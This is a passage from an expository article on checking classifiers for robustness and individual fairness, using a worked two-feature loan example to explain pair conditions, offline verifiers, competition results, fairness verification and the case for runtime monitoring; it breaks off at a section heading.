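# Runtime monitoring of black-box classifiers for robustness and individual fairness

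## Classifiers, similar inputs and the ways of checking them

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loan applications, employers use them to screen candidates, and self-driving cars use them to recognise objects in camera images. People who rely on a classifier usually want it to give similar inputs the same label. Two nearly identical loan applications should not get opposite answers, and a photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog" after its pixels have changed imperceptibly. In image recognition, this property is called robustness. Where the inputs describe people, a closely related property is individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat people similarly when they are similar in the respects that matter for the decision.

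Developers mostly check a classifier for robustness and individual fairness before it is deployed. A runtime monitor is a second program that checks the decisions of a classifier already in use and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received different outputs. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) gave a single definition that covers both properties and built monitors for it.

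Their monitors treat the classifier as a black box, whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings they cannot. The owner may keep the workings secret, or they may be open to inspection but too large to analyse, as with the image networks of more than 350 million parameters that Gupta and colleagues monitored. A decision is one input together with the classifier's output for it, such as a photograph and the label "cat", or a loan application and the answer "refused".

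### A loan classifier with two features

Suppose a lender's classifier looks at two features, income and debt, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It approves an application if income minus debt is at least 0.20. Three people apply, in this order:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Income minus debt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | approved |
| A | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 | approved |
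| B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 | refused |

The three rows, in order of arrival, form a decision sequence, which is the list of decisions the classifier has made so far in deployment. An outside observer would see the incomes, debts and outputs, but not the 0.20 rule. The observer could still notice that A and B have nearly the same income and debt but got opposite decisions.

To check whether two inputs are "nearly the same", a program needs a distance, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of inputs. In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues require only that the number is never negative, that every input is at distance zero from itself, and that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x.

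This field mostly uses two distances, L∞ and L2, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) define in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single feature. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. Between A and B, income changes by 0.02 and debt by 0.01, so their L∞ distance is 0.02 and their L2 distance is √(0.02² + 0.01²), or about 0.022.

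The choice of distance measure hardly matters with two features, but it does with thousands. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, consists of 3,072 numbers. If every number changes by 8/255 (eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255), the L∞ distance is only 0.03, while the L2 distance is about 1.7. If a single number changes from its minimum to its maximum, both distances are exactly 1. Of these two changes, an L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows only the faint change to every number, while an L2 limit of 1 allows only the large change to one number.

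Outputs also need a distance. The simplest distance between two labels is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. For scores or probabilities, the distance can be the difference between them.

### The pair condition

Write D for the classifier, d_X for the distance between inputs and d_Z for the distance between outputs. Fix two positive numbers: ε, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and δ, which sets how far apart their outputs may then be. Gupta and colleagues call D input-output robust for a pair of inputs x and x′ if

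d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε implies d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ.

When the outputs are labels, with distance 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, any δ below 1 reduces the condition to "similar inputs get the same label". A pair of similar inputs with dissimilar outputs is a violation.

In the loan example, with the L∞ distance and ε = 0.05, A and B form a violation because they are 0.02 apart and have different labels. C is 0.13 from A and 0.15 from B, too far from either for the condition to apply. With ε = 0.01, the same classifier and applicants would produce no violation. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, whose value the mathematics does not determine.

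The condition applies to a single pair of inputs. Local robustness, global robustness and the runtime property that monitors check all use this condition, but they differ in which pairs they cover.

The condition also compares the classifier's decisions only with each other, so a lender that refuses everybody satisfies it. This is a limitation, but it makes monitoring easier, because a monitor can detect that applicants A and B got different answers without knowing whether B would have repaid the loan.

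A classifier can be robust without judging images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with four image classifiers trained for robustness and 1,008 images generated so that pairs of the classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels. On images generated to make a given classifier disagree with another, its label matched a participant's choice 49 to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that participant's choice 85 to 87% of the time.

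### Pixels and meanings

Adversarial robustness is the best-known instance of the pair condition. The inputs are usually images, and the distance is L∞ or L2 on the pixel values. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to change the classifier's answer. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known network, Inception v3, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change people cannot see.

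Ten years later the problem is smaller but persists. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue of classifiers trained to resist such attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them labels 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack therefore found a neighbour within the limit that gets a different label for at least 18% of the images. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs where the usual limit is 4/255, attacks reduce the accuracy of the four models that Reznik and colleagues used from 71–80% to 42–62%. Gupta and colleagues adopted both limits as values of ε for their monitors.

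Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points out that blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but leaves it only a small L2 distance from the original. Conversely, two photographs of the same dog taken one step apart look alike but differ in nearly every pixel. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments of image patches and found that the internal activations of an image-recognition network predicted them far better than the traditional formulas did.

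Semantic robustness builds on this idea. A second model S, separate from the classifier, turns each input into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers meant to capture its content. The distance between two inputs is the distance between their embeddings, d_X(x, x′) = ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖, and the pair condition stays the same. Gupta and colleagues used DINOv2, an image model that reduces each picture to 384 numbers. The drawback is that similarity now depends on the second model, so the check misses whatever the embeddings fail to capture.

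A classifier can also be right to change its label when the meaning of the input changes. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) took a photograph of gyoza (Japanese dumplings) and moved its embedding step by step towards "triangular". The label stayed the same for 77% of the way, then changed to "samosa". Few people would call that a fault, since samosas are triangular. It makes sense to require semantic robustness only while ε is small enough that the correct label stays the same.

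### People

Baum and colleagues describe measures of individual fairness as robustness measures in which the relevant differences are between representations of human beings and depend heavily on context. They caution that the input is only a representation. For example, two applicants with identical rows in a lender's table may differ in important ways that the table leaves out.

The classic definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. One of their motivating cases was an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company then used to decide which card to offer to whom. Their classifier M is randomised: it assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. It is fair if, for every two people x and y,

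D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D (here a distance, no longer the classifier) measures how different their distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A common choice for D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. With only two outcomes, approval and refusal, this is simply the difference between two people's chances of approval.

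The loan classifier violates this definition when d is L∞. A's chance of approval is 1 and B's is 0, a difference of 1, but the definition allows only 0.02. A lender could comply by approving each applicant with probability (1 + income − debt)/2. A's chance would then be 0.61 and B's 0.595, a difference of 0.015, which is within the limit. But C, who easily clears the old threshold, would be refused more than a quarter of the time. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everybody the same chances always satisfies the condition, so they treat fairness as a constraint and look for the classifier that best serves the lender's purposes while meeting it.

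Under the Lipschitz condition, the limit on how much two people's outcomes may differ grows steadily with the distance between them, whereas the pair condition sets a fixed limit of δ up to distance ε and no limit beyond it. If the Lipschitz condition lets outputs differ by at most a constant L times the distance between inputs, every classifier that meets it also meets the pair condition with δ = L·ε. The converse fails, because the pair condition allows a jump of size δ between two almost identical inputs. Baum and colleagues regard the Lipschitz condition as too rigid for practice, because no single L can permit a small local jump and also forbid the same rate of change over a longer distance. They let any function of the input distance set the limit, which makes the pair condition a special case.

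Someone has to supply d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to argument, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Much of the later literature avoids this difficulty by considering only protected attributes, such as race, sex or age, which should play no part in the outcome. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) calls a classifier individually fair if any two possible inputs that differ in a protected attribute but agree on every other attribute receive the same label. For example, two people of the same occupation, age and marital status but of different race must get the same prediction.

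Biswas and Rajan also define ε-fairness, a stricter test because it treats more pairs of people as similar. The other attributes may also differ slightly, for example age by five years, and the labels must still agree. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, by Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, uses a comparable rule, under which two people are similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ on each numerical attribute by no more than a fixed margin α. Neither rule requires a finely graded measure of how similar two people are. Both fit the pair condition once the distance ignores the protected attribute, although Biswas and Rajan count only pairs that differ in that attribute, while Ruoss and colleagues also include pairs of the same race.

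A classifier can pass one version and fail the other. Suppose the lender also records which of two ethnic groups each applicant belongs to, but the 0.20 rule ignores this entry. Applicants with the same income and debt then always get the same answer, so the lender passes the strict comparison. But if A belongs to one group and B to the other, the lender fails ε-fairness even though it never used ethnicity, because their incomes and debts differ by less than 0.05 and they get different answers.

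Group fairness, unlike robustness and individual fairness, requires some rate to be nearly equal across social groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank as its example and compares, among other things, the probability that a member of each group gets a loan. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would give each group the same probability but would often treat near-identical people differently.

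### Before deployment and after

Testing runs the classifier on inputs that developers have picked or generated and checks the results for violations. Before deployment, offline verification tries either to prove that no violation exists, near a chosen input or across all possible inputs, or to find one. Runtime monitoring compares the decisions a deployed classifier makes and reports each violation as it occurs.

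A test can miss adversarial examples that a stronger test would find. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. A proof would have settled whether such examples existed, but proofs are harder to get, and many proof methods need access to the classifier's internals. Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's tool, for example, uses the network's weights.

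A monitor for the lender needs only the rows of the table. It stores C's decision and raises no alarm, because A is 0.13 away from C. When B arrives, the monitor raises an alarm because B is 0.02 away from A and has the opposite label. The rows do not show whether the lender should have approved B or refused A.

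## What local and global verification prove before deployment

Offline verification covers inputs that nobody has submitted yet. A local verifier tries to prove robustness around one chosen input, and a global verifier tries to prove it for every possible pair of similar inputs.

### One fixed input or every possible pair

Write X for the set of all possible inputs. A classifier D is locally robust at an input x₀ if

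for every x in X, d_X(x₀, x) ≤ ε implies d_Z(D(x₀), D(x)) ≤ δ.

It is globally robust if

for every x and every x′ in X, d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε implies d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ.

The loan classifier is simple enough to verify by hand. It approves an application if the score, income minus debt, is at least 0.20. Under the L∞ distance with ε = 0.05, a neighbour's income and debt can each differ from the applicant's by at most 0.05, so their scores can differ by at most 0.10. If an applicant's score is more than 0.10 from the threshold, every neighbour's score is on the same side of it, and the classifier is locally robust at that applicant.

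Applicant C, with a score of 0.45, passes easily, but A (0.22) and B (0.19) fail. Almost everyone whose score is less than 0.10 from the threshold has a neighbour with the opposite answer. The exceptions are at the edge of the permitted range. For example, an applicant with income 1 and debt 0.88 is refused, and so are all their neighbours, because income cannot go above 1.

Global robustness means local robustness at every point of X, but developers cannot prove it by collecting local proofs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover a high-dimensional input space. Each local proof also takes time and implies nothing about inputs outside its neighbourhood.

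### How a local verifier works

A neural network is harder to analyse than a single subtraction. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

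If the network gives x₀ the label y, local robustness means that the score of y stays above every other label's score throughout the neighbourhood of x₀. As Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, computing the smallest margin between y's score and the highest other score exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. Most verifiers instead compute a lower bound on this minimum. If the bound is positive, the network is locally robust at x₀.

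Verifiers compute such guaranteed numbers by bound propagation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy network small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 2.2.

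1. **Intervals.** The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 3. This bound is correct but loose, because x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then the second neuron gives 0.

2. **Straight lines.** To keep track of such dependencies, the verifier carries formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network. The first neuron never receives a negative number, so its ReLU changes nothing. The second may receive either sign, so the verifier encloses its ReLU between two straight lines. If the number z entering a ReLU can range from l (negative) to u (positive), the method that Song and colleagues describe gives both lines the slope u/(u − l). Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The output is then at most (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂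 + 0.5, which is never more than 2.5. That is tighter, but still above 2.2.

3. **Branching.** The verifier now splits the problem at the neuron that caused the trouble. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is exactly 2x₁. If x₁ is smaller, the output is exactly x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the claim is proved.

This combination is called branch and bound. In a real network, the verifier repeats it, splitting either the uncertain neurons or the input region into smaller cases. It stops when it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so much of the research concerns which neuron to split next and how to reduce the number of splits by tightening the bounds.

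A verifier can instead use a general constraint solver for the whole problem. For each uncertain ReLU, it introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether the neuron's input is positive. The rest of the network is then linear. The solver searches the neighbourhood for an input that gets a different label, and if none exists, the network is locally robust there. Many verifiers run bound propagation first, because each neuron whose sign it determines no longer needs a variable.

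A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it declares true everything that is true. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete: it could not confirm the limit of 2.2 in the toy network, although the limit holds. Branch and bound can be complete if it has unlimited time, but with a deadline it too must sometimes answer "unknown". A program that searches for adversarial examples and declares the classifier robust when it finds none is complete, because it never misses a robust input, but unsound, because its search may have overlooked one that exists.

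An "unknown" is therefore not evidence of a fault. A "true" from a sound verifier is a proof about the network as a mathematical function, and Szász and colleagues show that this function can differ from the program that runs in deployment.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020 on equal-cost hardware, with a time limit for each task. A typical task consists of one network, one input image and one value of ε. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools attempted 3,373 tasks in the main track of the 2026 round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor and solved 3,164 tasks (94%). The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent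 Claude Code, solved 3,108.

Verifiers have improved quickly. One set of tasks uses ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In 2017, the first verifier to attempt these tasks took between seconds and days, and never finished some of them. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within about two minutes each. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. The changes allowed were to a single pixel in some properties and to all 150,528 input values in others.

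Network size is only part of the difficulty. The best tool settled just 80% of the tasks on two networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, even though these networks have fewer than 4 million parameters. That percentage understates what verifiers can do, because the proposers had removed the images that simple bound propagation could settle.

Transformers, the architecture behind most recent large models, remain hard to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 tasks on them at ε = 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's proposers had excluded most images with known adversarial examples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything robust would also have scored well.

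Verifiers themselves have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 of these penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one. One set of tasks contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, in order to catch verifiers that wrongly report a property as proved.

The clearest drawback of training a classifier to be verifiable is lower accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds each. Of the two networks tested with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, the better one labelled 57.19% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.49% both correct and robust. A developer can therefore choose between a classifier that provably resists all attacks within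 this limit on about a third of images and one, like the most robust model in Bunzel's survey, that resists known attacks on three quarters.

Semantic similarity causes a different problem. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties because they usually have no formula. The competition includes a workaround for text. The proposers took sentences that people might put to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is human, and generated rewordings with the same meaning. For each sentence, they embedded all the versions and drew the smallest box containing them. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. But a box also contains points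 that correspond to no sentence, so some of those counterexamples may be inputs that nobody could type.

### Why plain global robustness is out of reach

A classifier that outputs at least two different labels over a continuous input space cannot be globally robust, however small ε is.

To prove this for any ε > 0, let a and b be two inputs with different labels. If the input space is a box, as in the loan example, we can mark points along the straight line from a to b so that each is at most ε from the next. The first point has a's label and the last has b's, so two successive points somewhere along the line must have different labels, and that pair is a violation.

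The same holds for any connected input space, meaning one that cannot be split into two disjoint, non-empty open sets. Suppose there were no violation for some ε, and let U be the set of inputs with a's label. Every input within ε of a point in U would have the same label and so be in U, and every input within ε of a point outside U would also be outside it. U and its complement would then both be open. Since U contains a and its complement contains b, the space would not be connected, which is a contradiction.

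The lender approves an applicant with income 0.60 and debt 0.40, who is exactly at the threshold, but refuses one with the same debt and any lower income. A smaller ε makes such pairs rarer among real applicants but cannot eliminate them.

Both assumptions are necessary. The argument fails if the output is a probability, because a probability can change gradually. For example, the randomised rule that approves with probability (1 + income − debt)/2 is globally robust with δ = ε, because changing income and debt by ε each changes the probability by at most ε. The argument also fails if the input space has gaps. If the lender recorded income and debt only in steps of 0.10, two different rows could never be within 0.05 of each other, so the condition would hold trivially.

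### Making exceptions near the boundary

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only where the classifier is confident. They define confidence as the score of the winning label minus the highest score of any other label, and call a classifier δ-globally robust for a label if no permitted change alters that label on any input with confidence at least δ. This δ is a confidence level, unlike the output tolerance in the pair condition. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ for which the classifier is robust in this sense. If the loan classifier's confidence is the distance between the score and 0.20, the hand calculation above gives 0.10 as the smallest δ.

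VHAGaR bounds the smallest δ from below by finding attacks that succeed at a given confidence, and from above by proving that a given value is high enough. On small image classifiers with a three-hour limit, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, against 154.7 for an older verifier. In one experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen blacked out a 3-by-3 square in the centre of handwritten digits, and VHAGaR found exactly how confident a network must be that an image is a "2" for this change never to make it answer "3". The guarantee covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of the images that make sense, so δ may be higher than real photographs or digits would require.

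*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies the same idea to robustness and fairness together. Athavale and colleagues later distinguished two versions of it. In both, confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label, and τ is a threshold:

- **Asymmetric:** if two inputs are similar and the network is confident about at least one of them, they must get the same label.
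- **Symmetric:** if two inputs are similar and the network is confident about both of them, they must get the same label.

A network might label a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels change, "cat" with 60%. If τ is 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric condition is enough when the operator rejects low-confidence outputs or passes them to a person.

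For the loan classifier, the asymmetric condition requires confident cases to score more than 0.10 from the threshold, because nobody similar to a confident case may be on the other side. The symmetric condition requires a distance of only more than 0.05, because two confident applicants with opposite answers then have scores more than 0.10 apart, and similar applicants' scores never differ by that much.

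*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the exception into the classifier. Its networks have an extra label, "abstain", and two similar inputs must get the same label unless the network abstains on one of them. The network abstains when the winning score's lead is too small, given a proven limit on how fast its scores can change. This design guarantees global robustness without a separate search. The walk from a to b no longer produces a violation, because it must pass through a band of abstentions too wide to cross in one step. For the lender, the band would contain everyone whose score is within 0.05 of the threshold.

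A and B are in that band. If the lender sends such cases to a loan officer, the guarantee covers every decision the classifier still makes. If the lender keeps approving A and refusing B automatically, the proof is still valid but does not cover those two decisions.

### Searching over two copies

One more run of the classifier is enough to refute local robustness at a known input. Athavale and colleagues class global robustness as a "2-safety" property because a counterexample to it always takes two runs. The standard approach is to verify two copies of the network side by side, one given input x and the other x′, where x and x′ are at most ε apart. The verifier tries to prove that the two copies' labels cannot differ.

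Bounding each copy separately discards most of the information about how the two are related. In the toy network, each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so subtracting one range from the other allows a difference of up to 2, even when both copies receive the same input and the true difference is 0. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, carries a separate bound on the difference between the copies through every layer. It writes each of the inputs x and x′ as a shared part plus a small individual part. For a feature between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, the shared part ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, and each copy adds its own value between −0.05 and 0.05. Athavale and colleagues proved that this covers exactly the pairs at most 0.1 apart.

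Splitting the input region also needs more care with two copies. If a verifier split the loan applicants at an income of 0.61 and checked each half separately, A and B would be in different halves, and neither check would find the violation. TwoSafe therefore lets the pieces overlap slightly.

In 2024, verifiers of this kind could handle networks with about 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe verified a network with 500, which recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor readings. The network's developers had trained it with a penalty that makes verification easier. With ε = 0.001 on inputs from −1 to 1, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition in under three seconds for every threshold from 60% to 99%. With ε = 0.01, it proved the symmetric condition at a threshold of 90% but found a counterexample at 60%.

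An ACAS Xu network took much longer to verify, even though it has fewer neurons. At ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 70%, the asymmetric proof took 6,742 seconds, nearly two hours. It covered only a slice of the input space in which two of the five inputs could vary by just 0.05, so "global" here means every pair of inputs in the region the developer chose. Verifying such a region takes substantial computation even for a network of a few hundred neurons, and the image networks that Gupta and colleagues monitored are far larger.

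### Verifying individual fairness

Individual fairness concerns pairs of people, so proving it for everybody requires global verification. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) treats global robustness as a form of fairness for this reason.

Whether the class boundary causes fairness failures depends on who counts as similar. The 0.20 rule passed the strict comparison, in which only the protected attribute differs, but failed ε-fairness, which also allows small differences in income. Zhao and colleagues point out that any classifier whose answer depends on income will fail when such differences are allowed. Fairness verifiers have dealt with this in different ways.

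In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020), John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha built verifiers for simple models. These cover linear classifiers, such as the lender's rule, and two kinds of kernel classifier, which have curved boundaries. The verifiers search for a pair of valid inputs that are close under a chosen distance but get different labels or very different scores. They are sound but not complete, so they may fail to confirm that a fair model is fair.

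Benussi, Patane and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022). They avoid the problem at the decision boundary by requiring global robustness of the scores instead of the labels. They learn the distance from data, for example as a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each attribute varies and how the attributes correlate. Their verifier bounds the network's non-linear functions above and below with piecewise-linear functions over the whole input space, then passes the result to a mixed-integer solver. They tested it on small fully connected networks for tables of personal data.

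Fairify, a tool by Biswas and Rajan, can check both the strict comparison and ε-fairness. It divides the input space into regions, removes the neurons that are never active in each one, and gives the smaller network to a constraint solver. Even when the solver cannot settle every region, a developer learns where the network is provably fair and where it is not. Biswas and Rajan ran Fairify on 25 networks trained on tables of personal data.

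*FairQuant*, by Kim, Wang and Wang (2025), quantifies this partial result. Using the strict comparison, it computes the percentage of possible individuals whose label provably stays the same when the protected attribute changes. It bounds the network's output over a region and splits the region if the bound is too loose to decide whether the label can change. Zhao and colleagues generalised this procedure to other kinds of model, but their version gave only a lower bound on the percentage and scaled poorly.

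Their own method covers tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and often beat neural networks on tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 300, and each path through it leads to a number. In one of their examples, three small trees with 3, 4 and 2 paths are used to decide on loans. The paths can be combined in 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways, and each combination describes a box, possibly empty, of applicants who all get the same output with the same confidence. The verifier can look for pairs of boxes that contain similar people with opposite outputs, instead of searching a continuous space. It considers only inputs classified with confidence above a threshold, allows small differences in the unprotected attributes, and reports lower and upper bounds on the share of such inputs that are treated fairly, which tighten the longer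 it runs.

The percentage of the input space on which a classifier is robust can differ greatly from the percentage of people for whom it is robust. With ε = 0.05, the loan classifier is locally robust on about 84% of the square of possible incomes and debts, yet two of its three actual applicants fall in the remaining 16%. If many people apply because they think they will just qualify, 84% will overstate the share of applicants for whom the classifier is robust.

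### Training for a certificate

Developers can also train a classifier so that proofs about it are more likely to succeed. Ruoss and colleagues' method, LCIFR, divides the work between two organisations. One holds the data and trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a list of numbers. The other trains a classifier on these lists. For a given person, the first organisation proves that the encodings of all similar people lie within a certain distance of that person's own. The second proves that its classifier gives the same label everywhere within that distance. Together, the two proofs show that everyone similar to this person gets the same decision.

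The division is practical because only the data holder needs to understand the similarity rule, and the second organisation solves an ordinary local robustness problem. But the certificate is local and covers only one person and those similar to them, so a new applicant needs a new certificate. Ruoss and colleagues worked with small networks on tabular data, for which a solver can complete both proofs.

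Khedr and Shoukry aimed for a global guarantee in *CertiFair* (2022). Their verifier is sound and complete for ReLU networks and checks all pairs of people who are similar under a chosen distance. During training, they penalize the network whenever similar people get different outputs, and afterwards they compute provable bounds on the network's fairness. The penalty improves these bounds but does not guarantee perfect fairness. This follows from the boundary argument, since a network that uses income to decide will always treat some similar people differently if similar people may differ slightly in income.

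### Access to the weights

All of these proofs require access to the classifier's internals. Bound propagation multiplies by each layer's weights, a constraint solver uses those weights in its equations, and the method for tree ensembles uses the split conditions in each tree. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot produce any of these proofs.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, treats the network as a black box and doesn't use its weights. It samples inputs spread evenly over the region, then searches near those that produced the most extreme outputs. A counterexample found this way still disproves the property. When SobolBox finds none, it may report that the property holds, but its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It settled 559 of the 3,373 tasks, the fewest of any tool except one with a bug in its output.

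Cryptography lets an outsider get a proof about a network while its weights stay secret. Song and colleagues built SecureCROWN, which lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input run bound propagation together. Each splits their secret numbers into two random-looking shares, keeps one and sends the other to the other party. Their computers then compute on the shares, so neither party sees the other's data. The owner of the input learns one number, the guaranteed lower bound on the margin between two labels. If it is positive, no permitted change to the input can make the second label score higher than the first; otherwise the result is "unknown". In tests, the calculation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds and gave the same verdicts as ordinary verification.

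So far, SecureCROWN handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the number and size of the layers must be public. It also relies on both sides following the rules. A bank that wanted to mislead an auditor could enter the weights of a different, more robust network and get a valid certificate for that network. Each run covers one input and one pair of labels, so it establishes local robustness at best. The owner doesn't have to disclose the weights but does have to cooperate. If the owner refuses, an outsider can observe only the classifier's decisions.

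## Why checks on anticipated inputs can miss failures in deployment

Developers have to choose the inputs for a local check before they know who will apply for a loan or what a camera will see. Gupta and colleagues build their case for monitoring on this. With one further premise, from research on deployed networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. A local proof covers one chosen input and its neighbourhood.
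2. Many live inputs fall outside every neighbourhood that developers have checked.
3. A proof about one neighbourhood puts no constraint on the classifier elsewhere.
4. The program that runs in deployment may differ from the network that the verifier analysed.

If this is right, a classifier can pass every check and still give two similar live inputs different outputs.

### Two certified inputs and a violation

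Suppose the lender tests its classifier on two invented applicants, one with income 0.90 and debt 0.20 and the other with income 0.20 and debt 0.60. Their scores are 0.70 and −0.40, both more than 0.10 from the threshold, so with ε = 0.05 a verifier proves the classifier locally robust at both. After deployment, A and B get opposite answers even though they are only 0.02 apart.

Both proofs are correct, but they cover only two squares with sides of 0.10, which together make up 2% of the possible combinations of income and debt. A is 0.28 from the nearest test applicant and B is 0.30 away. Even C, a comfortable case, is 0.15 away.

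Larger neighbourhoods would not have helped, because everyone in a certified neighbourhood gets the same label, so none could include both A and B. The lender could have proved robustness up to a distance of 0.25 around the first test applicant, which includes C but not A. For any classifier that outputs labels, two inputs that form a violation never lie in the same certified neighbourhood, so a classifier can have perfect results on a test set and still have violations elsewhere.

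The proofs also don't constrain the classifier outside the two squares. Suppose the lender had instead approved everyone with an income of at least 0.50. Both proofs would still succeed, since incomes are at least 0.85 in one square and at most 0.25 in the other. But this rule would approve both A and B. An auditor who knows only the two certificates therefore cannot tell whether A and B get the same decision.

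This logical point does not settle how informative tests are in practice. A classifier that is robust at 10,000 test inputs may well be robust at most live inputs if they closely resemble the test inputs.

### How far live inputs lie from test inputs

Network designers want to know whether a classifier is robust in all "relevant" neighbourhoods. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that these neighbourhoods have no formal description, so designers often check the ones around a test set.

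If a lender uses two features and has thousands of test applicants, the neighbourhoods around those applicants could contain nearly everyone who applies, but the neighbourhoods around test images contain almost no new photographs. A limit of 8/255 lets each number in a CIFAR-10 image vary over about a sixteenth of its range. A new photograph lies in a test image's neighbourhood only if all 3,072 numbers are within the limit, which practically never happens unless someone made it from the test image.

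*Science of Safe AI* warns that in medicine, each new patient may be unlike the training data. It also notes that researchers mostly study small, bounded changes to pixel values, whereas in practice camera images change because of rain, fog or someone altering the scene.

Developers also have to anticipate how large a change will be. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test of whether an image classifier could be certified against shearing, which slants the picture. The verifier certified 76 of 100 correctly classified test images for shears of up to 0.1, but only 4 for shears of up to 0.2. It had a 20-minute time limit, so some of the 96 images it did not certify at the larger range may also be robust.

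### Robustness on shifted images

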